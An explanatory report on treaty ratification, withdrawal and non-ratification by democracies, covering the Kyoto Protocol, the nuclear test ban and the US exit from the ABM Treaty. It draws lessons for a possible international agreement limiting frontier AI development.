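# Treaty withdrawal, elections and non-ratification: how democracies leave agreements, and what this means for AI restraint

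## How states make and leave international commitments

Treaties and other international agreements are promises between states, and no higher authority enforces them. A state can keep an agreement, break it secretly or leave it openly, and a government deciding whether to sign has to guess which its partner will do. A common view holds that democracies cheat secretly less than autocracies do but leave openly more often, by giving notice of withdrawal, electing a new government that reverses course, or signing and never ratifying.

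That reputation now matters for artificial intelligence. Several researchers have proposed that the leading states agree to restrain AI, for instance by capping the computing power used to train any one system. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) imagined such a pact between the NATO members and China and assumed, pessimistically, that no signatory could halt another's AI development by technical means. Material pressure would then do little to hold the great powers to the deal, and they would comply mainly to protect their reputations. How far other states could rely on a country's promise would therefore depend largely on its record of keeping agreements and how easily it could legally withdraw.

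### From negotiation to entry into force

Most of the relevant law is in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which entered into force in January 1980 and now has 119 parties. The United States signed it in 1970 and has never ratified it, but American officials accept much of it as customary law, the unwritten law that grows out of states' settled practice. The Convention defines a treaty as any written agreement between states under international law, so an agreement called a "protocol" or a "pact" also counts.

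States first adopt a treaty's text. This requires the consent of all the states that drew it up, except at an international conference, where two-thirds of those voting can adopt the text unless the same majority chooses another rule. Representatives then sign. A signature can bind a state immediately if the treaty provides for it, but governments usually sign major treaties subject to ratification. Each government then obtains whatever domestic approval its constitution requires, and either exchanges a formal instrument with its partners or deposits one with the depositary, the official or government that keeps the treaty's records. Lawyers use "ratification" only for this last international act, though in ordinary usage it also includes the domestic approval.

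Even then, the treaty may not yet bind anyone. A treaty usually sets a condition for its entry into force, such as a certain number of ratifications. If it sets none, it enters into force only when every negotiating state has consented to be bound. The parties must then carry out the treaty in good faith and cannot use domestic law to excuse a failure to do so. A government is therefore still in breach if its legislature refuses the money needed to comply.

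Under Article 18, a state that has signed a treaty but not ratified it must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's "object and purpose". This duty is much weaker than a duty to comply. For example, a state that has signed a treaty to cut emissions does not yet have to cut them. The duty ends if the state makes clear that it does not intend to become a party, which it can do by announcing that it will not ratify.

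### The ways out

Not ratifying a signed treaty is the least visible way to leave it. The Convention sets no deadline for ratification, so a state can wait for decades after signing without breaking any rule.

A state that has ratified a treaty needs a legal ground to leave it. Article 54 allows withdrawal on the treaty's own terms, or at any time if all the parties consent. Most modern agreements have a withdrawal clause, and many require a notice period. Under Article 56, a party to a treaty without such a clause is presumed to have no right to withdraw unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. A party that does have this right must give at least twelve months' notice. The state remains bound during any notice period and may revoke its notice before it takes effect. Withdrawal ends the state's duty to perform the treaty from then on but does not undo what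 the parties have already done under it.

On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States out of the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, the 1992 treaty on which later climate agreements rest, but the order did not change the country's legal position. The Secretary-General of the United Nations (2026), as depositary, dated the formal act of withdrawal to 27 February 2026. The treaty has a one-year notice period, so the United States remains a party until 27 February 2027.

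Some arms-control treaties have a supreme-interests clause, under which a party may leave only if extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests, and must tell the other parties what those events are. The state that wants to leave decides for itself whether it meets this condition, but others may dispute its judgment. Finke gave the example of North Korea, whose exit from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty the United Nations does not recognize as legitimate.

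Two further grounds do not depend on the treaty's own wording. The first, under Article 60, is material breach, which means either an unlawful repudiation of the treaty or the violation of a provision essential to its purpose. If one party to a bilateral treaty commits such a breach, the other may terminate or suspend the treaty. If the treaty has more than two parties, the others may expel the offender or end the treaty only by unanimous agreement, but a party specially affected by the breach may suspend the treaty between itself and the offender. Any party other than the offender may also suspend its own obligations if the breach radically changes every party's position, as it might in a disarmament treaty.

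Article 62 concerns a fundamental change of circumstances, and its drafters made it hard to use. The parties must not have foreseen the change, and it must radically transform the obligations that remain. The old circumstances must also have been an essential basis of the parties' consent. A state cannot invoke a change caused by its own breach. An election result would hardly qualify, since everyone who signs with a democracy knows that elections are coming. For an AI agreement, Finke thought the change most likely to qualify was a state outside the agreement gaining a realistic chance to develop more advanced AI than the members. A government invoking either article must notify the other parties, give its reasons, and ordinarily wait three months for objections.

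A government can also leave a fixed-term treaty by doing nothing, because the treaty lapses unless the parties renew it. Finke saw a fixed term as appealing for AI because nobody can dispute whether a date has passed, but warned that developers who expected no renewal could spend the last part of the term preparing to race.

Political commitments are legally non-binding promises between governments, so none of these rules apply to them. A government can drop one at any time without violating international law, though doing so may cause diplomatic trouble.

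A state that covertly violates a treaty, unlike one that withdraws, remains a party, claims to comply and keeps benefiting from its partners' restraint. This is a legal breach, but its partners can invoke Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties only if they discover the violation.

### Who decides in the United States

American constitutional law uses "treaty" more narrowly than international law does, to mean an agreement that the president has ratified after two-thirds of the senators present approved it. This means 34 of the 100 senators can always block a treaty. The great majority of the country's binding agreements are executive agreements, which do not require that vote. The Congressional Research Service's *Withdrawal from International Agreements* (2018) distinguished the forms as follows.

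| Form | How the United States makes it | Binding in international law | How the United States ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two-thirds of the senators present consent; the president ratifies | Yes | The Constitution has no rule; presidents now usually act alone |
| Congressional-executive agreement | The president relies on a statute passed before or after the deal | Yes | The statute may prescribe a method; scholars dispute whether a president may act alone where Congress approved the finished deal |
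| Executive agreement under a treaty | The president relies on a treaty that the Senate approved earlier | Yes | The earlier treaty, or the Senate's conditions on it, may prescribe a method |
| Sole executive agreement | The president relies on his own constitutional powers | Yes | The president alone |
| Political commitment | The president makes a promise without legal force | No | The president alone, at any time |

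A president who cannot find 67 votes in the Senate therefore has other ways to make a deal, but the next president can usually undo less formal agreements as easily as they were made.

International commitments can also be hard to see. Scott Anderson's *Why We're Suing the State Department Over International Agreements* (2026) describes a suit by the legal publication *Lawfare* accusing the State Department of failing to disclose executive agreements and non-binding instruments as a statute requires. On 31 August 2026 a federal court let most of the case proceed.

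Ending full treaties has caused more argument. In the nineteenth century, presidents consistently ended treaties together with Congress, or at least the Senate. Presidents began to end them alone around 1900. The practice became much more common under Franklin Roosevelt and eventually became the norm.

The best-known challenge began when President Carter decided to recognize the government in Beijing and therefore gave notice ending a 1954 defense treaty with Taiwan. Senator Barry Goldwater and 24 other members of Congress sued. A district court agreed that Carter needed the approval of the Senate or of both houses. The appeals court reversed, giving great weight to the treaty's termination clause, which set no condition on who should invoke it.

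In *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court then threw out the appeals court's judgment and ordered the suit dismissed without deciding who was right. Justice Rehnquist, writing for four of the nine justices, called the matter a political question for the president and Congress to settle between themselves. Justice Powell wanted dismissal on the narrower ground that Congress as a body had not yet opposed the president, so there was no real conflict to judge. He thought Rehnquist's reasoning went much too far, because it would also make it a political question whether a president could declare a treaty in force after the Senate had rejected it, which the Constitution plainly answers. Only Justice Brennan would have upheld Carter's act, and he relied on the president's power to recognize foreign governments, which many treaties do not involve.

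*Goldwater* left open whether presidents may withdraw from treaties alone, though it is often read as ruling that they may. In 2002, a district court also declined to decide the question when 32 House members challenged President George W. Bush's withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. It found that the members lacked standing to sue and that the issue was a political question.

Lawyers still disagree about whether a US president can leave a treaty without legislative consent. Defenders of presidential power compare a treaty to a senior official, whom the Senate must confirm but the president can often dismiss. Harold Koh, a former State Department legal adviser, argues that leaving should take the same degree of legislative consent as joining, a "mirror image" rule that no court has adopted. His paper *Presidential Power to Terminate International Agreements* extends the argument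 beyond treaties to the Paris Agreement and even the Iran nuclear deal, which the Obama administration had treated as a political commitment.

Practice has gone the other way. Nevitt and Patel (2026), in *Can a President Unilaterally Withdraw—and Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?*, expected the US withdrawal to stand because Congress had passed no law to prevent it, even though the Senate had approved the treaty unanimously in 1992. They also thought a later president could probably rejoin on the basis of the 1992 vote, 90 days after depositing a new instrument. Congress has occasionally legislated limits on withdrawal from other agreements, which the Justice Department regards as an intrusion on the president's powers. A president cannot repeal a statute alone, so where Congress has written an agreement into American law, that law normally stays in force after withdrawal unless its own terms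 tie it to membership in the agreement.

### Parliamentary systems

Prime ministers seldom have the American president's difficulty in getting treaties ratified. In a parliamentary system, the government holds office because a majority of the legislature supports it, and that same majority can normally approve its treaties.

British ministers can ratify a treaty without a vote in Parliament. Under a 2010 act, explained in the UK Parliament's guide *Treaty*, they lay the treaty before both houses for 21 sitting days and may then ratify it unless either house objects. If the House of Lords objects, ministers can give their reasons and ratify anyway. If the Commons objects, a further 21 days begins each time ministers restate their case. The Hansard Society's *Parliamentary consent to treaty ratifications* traces the arrangement to a promise that a junior minister, Arthur Ponsonby, made in 1924.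 British ministers, like American presidents, can also avoid the procedure. According to Westminster Brief's *Treaty Scrutiny in Westminster (International Agreements Committee Report)*, a speaker in a Lords debate in March 2026 complained that the Home Office frequently chose non-binding arrangements over treaties when dealing with other countries on removing migrants.

PoliticsHome's *Our Parliament has little influence over UK treaties* called Britain an international outlier, but parliamentary governments elsewhere can also usually ratify what they sign, because they have a majority. That majority doesn't protect a treaty partner after the next election, when another party may control the votes.

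### Unwilling and unable

Robert Putnam's *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988) supplied the vocabulary that political scientists use for this difficulty. It describes negotiation as a two-level game. At Level I, leaders bargain with one another, and at Level II, each leader must get the result approved by the people at home whose consent it needs. Putnam used "ratification" loosely to mean any such consent, formal or not. A trade union, for example, can defeat an austerity plan by refusing to cooperate with it. Autocracies and partial democracies have Level II players too. In 1930, Japan's military had a special role in approving a naval treaty. A leader's "win-set" is the set of agreements that would win approval at home, and a deal is possible only where the two sides' win-sets overlap.

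Putnam distinguished two kinds of broken promise. Voluntary defection is reneging by a government that could have kept its promise but preferred not to. Involuntary defection happens when a leader cannot deliver because ratification fails. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks in the 1960s, for example, American negotiators agreed to abolish a protectionist method of valuing certain imports, but Congress refused to go along.

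Putnam's main case suggests that partners can worry more about a leader failing to win approval at home than about a leader choosing to renege. At the Bonn summit of 1978, President Carter promised to lift controls on American oil prices. Germany and Japan kept their side of the bargain more than six months before he kept his, which should have strongly tempted him to renege. Yet hardly anyone in his administration treated the pledge as optional. The negotiators had worried about whether Carter could get it through at home.

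When a new leader is elected and cancels a commitment before it is carried out, the defection is neither clearly voluntary nor clearly involuntary. The leader who signed the deal would have kept it, but the successor chose to cancel it. From the partner's perspective, the state as a whole has defected, and the goodwill of the original negotiator did not prevent it.

### The claimed asymmetry

The claim examined here is that democracies and autocracies tend to fail their partners in different ways. According to this argument, journalists, opposition parties, courts and disgruntled officials make it hard for a democracy to hide a violation, while legislatures and voters make it easy to abandon a commitment publicly; both conditions are weaker in an autocracy. Secret cheating is dangerous because the partner may go on restraining itself for years, unaware that the other side is pulling ahead.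 Open exit is usually lawful, and Schmidt observed in *Damaged Relations* that states write withdrawal clauses into treaties on purpose. Leaving instead of cheating may even be a sign of respect for the rules, Schmidt noted, yet the remaining members often see it as a betrayal. They worry because they have relied on the departing state and inspectors can do nothing about an announced departure. By the time the notice period ends, a state that kept its side of the bargain may have given up a lead that it cannot win back.

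## The Kyoto Protocol and the nuclear test ban: signed but not ratified

The Treaty of Versailles, which made peace with Germany after the First World War, was the first major treaty that an American president signed and the Senate then rejected. Woodrow Wilson had insisted on writing the League of Nations into its text. The Senate voted the treaty down in November 1919 and again in March 1920, when the vote was 49 to 35 in favor, seven short of the required two-thirds. The United States never joined the League, and it made a separate peace with Germany in 1921.

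France suffered a more direct loss. At the peace conference, its prime minister, Georges Clemenceau, had dropped his demand to detach the Rhineland from Germany. In exchange, Wilson and the British prime minister, David Lloyd George, promised to defend France against a German attack. The Senate never voted on Wilson's guarantee, and the British one lapsed because it depended on the American one. By then the peace terms, including France's concession, were fixed.

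### Kyoto

The Kyoto Protocol of December 1997 limited the greenhouse gas emissions of industrialized countries. Two years earlier, in Berlin, the parties to the UN climate convention had agreed that the coming talks would not introduce new commitments for developing countries. The Clinton administration accepted those terms against the advice of several members of Congress.

The Senate replied on 25 July 1997 by passing, 95 to 0, a resolution sponsored by Robert Byrd, a Democrat from West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska. The Byrd-Hagel resolution (U.S. Senate, *S. Res. 98*, 1997) set two conditions for signing any climate agreement. An agreement that bound industrialized countries to new limits also had to impose "new specific scheduled commitments" on developing countries within the same period, and no agreement could seriously harm the American economy. The resolution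 had no legal force, but ratification would need 67 votes in the same chamber.

To meet the condition on developing countries, American negotiators would have had to overturn the Berlin terms, and they failed to do so. They held out for a target of no increase over 1990 emissions until Vice President Al Gore arrived in Kyoto and told them to be more flexible, according to *Why the United States did not become a party to the Kyoto Protocol* (Hovi, Sprinz and Bang, 2010). They settled for a cut to 7% below 1990 levels, averaged over 2008–2012. The industrialized countries together were to cut by 5.2%. The Americans won much of the design they wanted, including trading in emission permits.

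In February 1998 four advisers sent Clinton a memo, the White House's *Signing Kyoto Protocol* (1998), about when to sign. They thought the key developing countries were very unlikely to be on board before the signing period closed a year later. Byrd had urged Clinton to wait, arguing that signing early would damage his credibility in dealing with those countries. The advisers recommended promising to sign without naming a date, partly because Clinton might then be able to sign after Congress had adjourned.

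An American diplomat signed the Kyoto Protocol on 12 November 1998, within a day of Argentina's president announcing that his country would accept a voluntary target. In *Statement by Vice President Gore on the United States' Signing*, Gore (1998) said that signing "imposes no obligations on the United States" and repeated that the administration would not send the protocol to the Senate without the "meaningful participation" of key developing countries. This was a softer test than Byrd and Hagel's, but the administration could not meet it either. According to Lipscomb, in *Memos regarding "Signing Kyoto Protocol" and "Climate Change COP-6 Negotiations Issues"*, Clinton's advisers were telling him by November 2000 that the United States was isolated on the question and that the State Department saw no realistic chance of a breakthrough. Clinton left office without submitting the protocol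 to the Senate.

George W. Bush had opposed Kyoto during his campaign. On 13 March 2001 he wrote to four Republican senators that it exempted 80% of the world, including China and India, and would seriously harm the economy. The Senate had raised the same two objections in 1997. *Text of a Letter from the President to Senators Hagel, Helms, Craig, and Roberts* (Bush, 2001) did not formally withdraw the American signature, but such a clear refusal ended the limited duty that the signature had created.

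American emissions in 2008–2012 averaged roughly 9% above their 1990 level, about 17% more than the Kyoto target would have allowed. That gap somewhat overstates the difference ratification would have made, because parties could buy credits abroad to cover an excess. Ratification did not guarantee cuts either. Canada ratified the protocol, emitted more than its target allowed and later withdrew.

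### What the American refusal was worth to Russia

Kyoto could enter into force only after at least 55 countries had ratified it, including industrialized countries that together produced at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. A German participant told Hovi and colleagues that the negotiators had wanted the option of going ahead without the United States. This was narrowly possible, since the United States produced about 36% of the group's emissions and the other countries produced the remaining 64%. Russia produced about 17%, so without Russia the rest could reach only 47%. Japan produced 8.5%, and its refusal would also have kept the protocol from entering into force as long as Australia, with 2%, stayed out.

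Japan, Canada and Russia used their position to win concessions. At Bonn in July 2001 the other parties let them count generous amounts of carbon absorbed by their forests toward their targets. Russia asked for more, and at Marrakesh that November its allowance was nearly doubled, to 33 million tonnes of carbon a year. It still did not ratify, partly because the American exit had removed the biggest likely buyer for its emissions permits. Russia had a large surplus of these to sell because its emissions had collapsed along with the Soviet economy. In May 2004 the European Union agreed terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization, and Vladimir Putin said Russia would speed up ratification. Russia ratified that November, and the protocol entered into force in February 2005.

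Because the United States refused to ratify, the remaining parties lost the American cuts and also had to weaken the agreement and offer a trade concession to save it. Several of the people Hovi and colleagues interviewed had not expected the parties to try. One Norwegian called it a big surprise that the EU put so much effort into winning over Russia.

### Did anyone expect the Senate to agree?

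The documents from 1997 don't fit very well with the view that Kyoto was a fraud, in which American negotiators promised what they knew the Senate would refuse, or with the view that it was an accident that surprised everyone.

American officials knew that the treaty they were likely to get would not pass the Senate. A memo to the secretary of state, included in Wampler's collection of declassified papers, *Kyoto Redux?* (2009), describes a White House meeting held by early September 1997. Those present agreed to make more specific demands of developing countries, although they expected other governments to reject them. The United States would then propose another round of talks on the subject and ratify Kyoto only if that round succeeded. According to a State Department strategy paper from about the same time, released by the National Security Archive (2015), the United States was already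 asking too much of other governments and too little to satisfy the Senate, but Clinton and Gore had called for success at Kyoto so often that ending the talks would cause a fierce backlash. A speech in the Congressional Record reports that the chief negotiator, Timothy Wirth, told senators before the conference that developing countries were very unlikely to be included.

Other governments had plenty of warning too. The Byrd-Hagel vote was public, and Clinton said in October 1997 that the United States would accept binding obligations only if key developing countries took part. Hagel and five other senators were in Kyoto, as Byrd (1998) told the Senate in *Global Climate Change* the month after the conference.

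Many Europeans still discounted the warning. Hovi and colleagues interviewed 26 German, Norwegian and American participants and observers. They asked open questions first, then read out three possible explanations for the American failure to join. Some Germans said that delegations had thought a determined president could push the treaty through. Another recalled the general reaction to Byrd-Hagel: "Parliaments pass resolutions all the time, without governments paying attention". That is a natural mistake for people from parliamentary systems. Others suspected the Americans of using the Senate as an excuse to extract concessions. They had some reason to, because a negotiator who can point to a difficult legislature often gets a better deal, whether or not the difficulty is real.

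Still, the interviewees gave most support to a less flattering explanation, that Clinton and Gore had already given up on ratification and wanted an agreement that made them look climate-friendly. The second most popular explanation was that Europeans mistook the Senate's resolution for a bluff. Few believed that Europe had preferred an ambitious treaty without the United States to a weaker one with it. The first explanation was also the most disputed, as some interviewees pointed out that the administration kept looking for a version the Senate might accept until its last months in office.

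These interviews took place in 2007 and 2008, when the outcome was known and many of those involved had reputations to protect. The 1997 papers are better evidence of what officials thought at the time, and they suggest that the administration was gambling. It accepted a treaty that could not pass as it stood, hoping to win over first the developing countries and then the senators. It told its partners about the condition but not how unlikely it thought success was.

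In 2001, the new president's decision to abandon the Kyoto Protocol probably shocked foreign leaders more than the Senate's attitude did. Bush also dropped his campaign promise to limit carbon dioxide at home at the same time. Partner countries had accepted emissions trading and other American ideas partly to get the United States to join, and those provisions stayed in the protocol even though it did not.

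### The test ban

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty forbids all nuclear explosions. Negotiators in Geneva needed consensus and failed to reach it, so supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September 1996 (IPPNW, *30 years later*, 2026). Clinton signed the treaty two weeks later and sent it to the Senate in 1997.

In the Senate, the test ban treaty became entangled with Kyoto. Jesse Helms, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, refused to take it up until Clinton had submitted both the Kyoto Protocol and amendments to a treaty on missile defense. In the fall of 1999, after Democrats had pressed for action, the Republican leadership suddenly offered them a vote within two weeks. Clinton soon saw that he would lose and asked for a delay, as did 62 senators, but changing the schedule required unanimous consent, which a few Republicans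 withheld. The leaders of Britain, France and Germany publicly urged approval, but on 13 October the treaty got only 48 votes, with 51 against and Byrd voting "present".

Opponents argued that the treaty would hinder efforts to modernize the American arsenal and that adversaries would cheat undetected, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. No later president has asked the Senate to vote again. Barack Obama promised in 2009 to pursue ratification "immediately and aggressively", but he never had enough votes.

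The test ban was a much clearer case than Kyoto of a president who could not get a treaty ratified. Clinton wanted it, submitted it to the Senate and lost. The Senate had passed no resolution warning him against the treaty before he signed, and in April 1997, also under Republican control, it had approved a ban on chemical weapons by 74 votes to 26. Treaty partners in 1996 would have had far less warning of the outcome than the Europeans had at Kyoto, which is not very reassuring.

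The treaty's entry-into-force rule is also far stricter than Kyoto's. An annex names 44 states that had nuclear reactors when it was negotiated, and every one of them must ratify. Nine of them are currently holding it up:

| Position | States |
|---|---|
| Never signed | India, North Korea, Pakistan |
| Signed but never ratified | China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, United States |
| Ratified, then revoked ratification | Russia |

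Under Kyoto's rule, Russia's ratification was valuable because it could bring the protocol into force. No single holdout can do that for the test ban, so each has little bargaining power and can always cite the others' failure to ratify. Several of these holdouts are autocracies, which counts against the idea that only democracies fail to ratify.

China signed on the same day as the United States. Its government says it supports the treaty, and since about 2000 it has said that its legislature, the National People's Congress, is reviewing the text. The Congress does not defy the Communist Party's leaders, so parliamentary procedure can hardly explain the delay. Many foreign analysts believe China is waiting for the United States to ratify. That is plausible but hard to prove, because China has its own reasons to keep the option of testing. It carried out only 45 tests, against more than 1,000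 by the United States, and is now expanding its arsenal.

The American vote had no such immediate effect on Russia, which ratified in June 2000, eight months after the Senate's refusal. In October 2023, during the war in Ukraine, Putin remarked that the United States had signed the treaty without ratifying it and that Russia could do the same. The lower house of parliament voted unanimously to revoke ratification, and Putin signed the law in November. Russia remained a signatory and said it would not test unless the United States did. The Senate's vote probably did not cause this decision, which came 24 years later during a much larger dispute, but it gave Putin a justification for openly revoking ratification.

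### Restraint without ratification

No country is known for certain to have exploded a nuclear device after signing the test ban. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017, but none of the three had signed.

This is weaker evidence for the power of a signature than it seems, because a state that intended to test had good reason not to sign. The Soviet Union, Britain and the United States had also stopped testing by 1992, before negotiations on the treaty began. China and France are stronger evidence, because both were still testing in 1996 and stopped in the months before they signed. China probably gave up something of real military value, since it had conducted so few tests.

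The United States gave up less by not testing than it would have by complying with Kyoto. In *Experts* (Losey, 2025), specialists agreed that if it resumed full testing, other countries would follow and get a chance to catch up on nuclear knowledge. The test ban was also easier to follow, because a government only has to refrain from testing, whereas meeting the Kyoto target would have required Congress to pass laws that raised the cost of energy. The test ban's monitoring network is already running, although the treaty is not in force, so a government that set off a sizable explosion could expect to be caught. These differences probably explain better than any respect for signatures why the United States kept to the test ban and ignored Kyoto.

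The moratorium has come under strain since October 2025, when President Trump announced that he had ordered nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary quickly denied any plan for nuclear explosions, and none had taken place by late September 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Russia also threatened to resume testing. Trump accused Russia and China of testing already, which they deny (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*).

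The most specific charge is that China set off a very small nuclear explosion at its Lop Nur site in June 2020, but the seismic data are inconclusive, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). IPPNW, a physicians' movement against nuclear weapons, states flatly that all signatories are complying, which goes further than the evidence allows. If China did test, an autocracy covertly violated a ban that the United States had openly declined to ratify, which is the contrast that the common view predicts.

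The treaty allows short-notice inspections to settle such doubts, but only once it is in force. Senators who voted against it because they feared undetected cheating therefore helped block one of the best ways to detect it. The United States has been looking for substitutes. In September 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for American warheads, set off an underground chemical explosion in Nevada to improve its ability to recognize small nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). A week later, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits amid concerns* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported that the Trump administration was pressing China to agree to mutual visits to nuclear sites.

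## The American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty

Unlike Kyoto and the comprehensive test ban, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty bound the United States. It was a 1972 agreement with the Soviet Union to limit defenses against long-range nuclear missiles, and it stayed in force for almost 30 years, until President George W. Bush withdrew.

### Why the superpowers limited their defenses

Each superpower relied on deterrence. Neither would attack first, because enough of the other's missiles would survive to destroy it in return. A defense that could stop those surviving missiles would weaken the threat of retaliation. Suppose a country expects 200 of its warheads to survive a first strike, and its rival builds 150 interceptors that each stop one. Only 50 warheads would get through, so the country has a strong reason to build more missiles, and its rival then has a reason to build more interceptors.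 This can happen even if the interceptors work poorly, because a cautious planner will assume that they might work well.

The United States and the Soviet Union wrote in the preamble to the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972) that limits on missile defenses "would be a substantial factor in curbing the race in strategic offensive arms". On the same day, they signed a five-year freeze on the number of their offensive missile launchers.

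Under the treaty, neither country could defend its whole territory. Each could protect its capital and one field of missile silos, with at most 100 interceptors at each site. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one site per country. The Soviet Union kept its system around Moscow. The United States chose to defend silos in North Dakota, but closed that site in 1976, within months of completing it. Article V banned developing, testing or deploying space-based, sea-based, air-based or mobile land-based systems. Each side monitored the other with satellites and other technical means, and both promised not to interfere with this monitoring.

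The treaty was of unlimited duration, but Article XV let a party withdraw on six months' notice if it cited extraordinary events "related to the subject matter of this Treaty" that it judged had jeopardized its supreme interests.

### From the missile-defense debate to the notice

In 1983 President Reagan proposed a partly space-based shield against Soviet missiles. Two years later his administration claimed that the treaty allowed it to test space-based defenses if they used new technologies, a reading that many senators rejected. After the Cold War, supporters of missile defense worried more about small arsenals in hostile states. In July 1998 a commission led by Donald Rumsfeld, later Bush's defense secretary, concluded that North Korea or Iran could build a missile able to reach the United States within about five years of deciding to. Six weeks later North Korea fired a three-stage rocket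 over Japan.

Congress responded in 1999 by passing a law, with large majorities in both parties, that committed the country to deploying a national missile defense as soon as the technology allowed. Clinton signed it and asked Russia to amend the treaty to permit 100 interceptors in Alaska, but Russia refused. In September 2000, after two failed interception tests that year, Clinton left the decision on deployment to his successor.

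Both parties thus supported some kind of limited defense, and the election mainly decided what would happen to the treaty. Bush had promised during his campaign to give notice of withdrawal if Russia would not agree to changes. He spent much of 2001 trying to persuade President Vladimir Putin to withdraw jointly. When Putin would not, Bush gave notice on 13 December 2001 to Russia and the former Soviet republics of Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine. The withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002. Within days, according to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*, crews broke ground in Alaska on a missile-defense site that the treaty had prohibited.

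### Were the events extraordinary?

In its diplomatic notes, reprinted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty*, the United States gave two main reasons for withdrawing. The first was that various states and other groups had acquired or sought weapons of mass destruction since 1972, and it had "recently been demonstrated" that some were prepared to use them against the United States. The second was that several states were developing long-range missiles. In his public remarks, Bush linked the decision to the attacks of 11 September, three months earlier.

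These reasons formally satisfied the clause, because it left the decision to the withdrawing party, and Putin did not dispute the American right to leave. But the case was weak on substance. The clause required events related to the treaty's subject, and the September 11 attackers used airliners, which no missile defense would have stopped. Foreign missile programs were related to the subject, but they had grown over decades, and North Korea did not test a missile of intercontinental range until 2017. Bush had also threatened to leave long before the attacks.

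His best argument was that a defense takes years to build, so a government that waits for the threat to arrive will be too late. That is reasonable as defense planning, but if a danger that may appear in ten years counts as an extraordinary event, almost any government can find one. The clause then gives a treaty partner little beyond six months' warning and a public explanation.

Bush also said that the treaty "prevents us from developing effective defenses". *The U.S. Exit From the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* (Acton, 2021) counters that the United States could legally have put 100 interceptors in North Dakota, which would have protected it from North Korea about as well as the 44 it later deployed in Alaska and California. This argument probably overstates how permissive the treaty was. Article I banned any defense of the national territory, wherever the interceptors stood, and Article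 V banned testing the sea-based systems the administration also wanted. A limited defense of the whole country would have needed Russia's agreement to an amendment.

### Mild first reactions and the end of START II

Putin responded within hours. His statement, which Russia's UN ambassador circulated (Lavrov, *Letter dated 13 December 2001*, 2001), called the decision "mistaken" but said that it did not threaten Russia's security, because Russia had long been able to overcome missile defenses. He asked for a legally binding agreement on deep cuts in offensive weapons. The White House welcomed the statement in its *Response to Russian Statement on U.S. ABM Treaty Withdrawal* (2001), and in May 2002 the two presidents signed a treaty reducing each side's deployed strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200.

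Putin could stay calm because the United States was years from having a working defense. It did not install its first interceptor in Alaska until 2004, and Russia had thousands of warheads. The breakout time, which is how long a state needs to gain a forbidden capability once it stops complying, was therefore much longer than the notice period.

Russia did carry out one threat. START II, signed in 1993, would have banned land-based missiles with more than one warhead. One such missile can destroy several enemy missiles in their silos, which tempts both sides to fire first. When the Russian parliament approved START II in April 2000, it listed an American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty among the events that would entitle Russia to leave (Russian Life, *U.S. Withdrawal from the ABM Treaty*, 2000). Bush therefore knew before he withdrew that Russia might leave START II in response. On 14 June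 2002, the day after the ABM Treaty ended, Russia declared itself no longer bound by START II.

The loss of START II was smaller than it looks, since the treaty had never entered into force. Russia had made its ratification conditional on American approval of several 1997 agreements, including some that updated the ABM Treaty. Clinton never submitted those agreements to the Senate, where Republicans opposed them, so START II was already stalled by non-ratification when the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty ended it.

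### Did the withdrawal cause an arms race?

On 1 March 2018, less than three weeks before a presidential election, Putin presented six new weapons to the Russian parliament. Cooper, in *Russia's Invincible Weapons*, lists a heavy intercontinental missile called Sarmat, a nuclear-powered cruise missile, a nuclear-powered underwater drone, an air-launched missile called Kinzhal, a hypersonic glider called Avangard and a laser. According to TASS's *Russia makes rapid headway in making new strategic weapons*, Putin asked what Russia had done about American missile defense "apart from protests and warnings", and answered that it had been working on these weapons ever since the United States left the ABM Treaty.

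Acton found this believable, noting that Russia first tested the glider in about 2004, two years after the withdrawal took effect. Lamb and Grego (2026), in *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous*, also argued that leaving the treaty and starting to deploy defenses gave Russia and China a strong incentive to speed up work on weapons that could evade them. In their view, rivals plan for what a defense might become as well as for what it can do now. That would explain why Russia worried about a system that had succeeded in only 11 of 19 tests and had 44 interceptors against well over 1,000 Russian warheads. Russian planners had known that the number of interceptors could not grow much under the treaty, but they lost that assurance when the withdrawal took effect in 2002.

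But several of the six weapons fit Putin's story badly. Soviet engineers were already working on hypersonic gliders in the 1980s, in response to Reagan's plans, while the ABM Treaty was still in force. Sarmat replaces an aging Soviet missile that Russia would have had to retire eventually. Kinzhal is carried by a fighter jet and cannot reach the American mainland from Russia, and Russia has used it against Ukraine. An analyst at Brookings thought Putin had little to offer ordinary Russians before the election and exaggerated the American threat to compensate.

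The weapons have also been slow to arrive. *What happened to Putin's six nuclear super weapons?* (Cole, 2026) reported satellite evidence that Sarmat had failed four of five tests and might only now be entering service. The nuclear-powered cruise missile had at least 13 tests after 2016, with only two partial successes, before an apparently successful long flight in October 2025. Both countries' deployed strategic warheads fell substantially in the decade after the withdrawal, so any arms race was at first in new types of weapon rather than in numbers.

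China had more to fear from a small defense than Russia did. In 2001 it had only about 20 missiles that could reach the continental United States, each with a single warhead, so a few dozen interceptors could in theory have stopped most of them. China has since put multiple warheads on some missiles, and in 2021 it tested an orbital weapon that releases a hypersonic glider. Acton saw both developments as responses to American missile defense. China's government now lists "missile penetration" among the capabilities it is improving.

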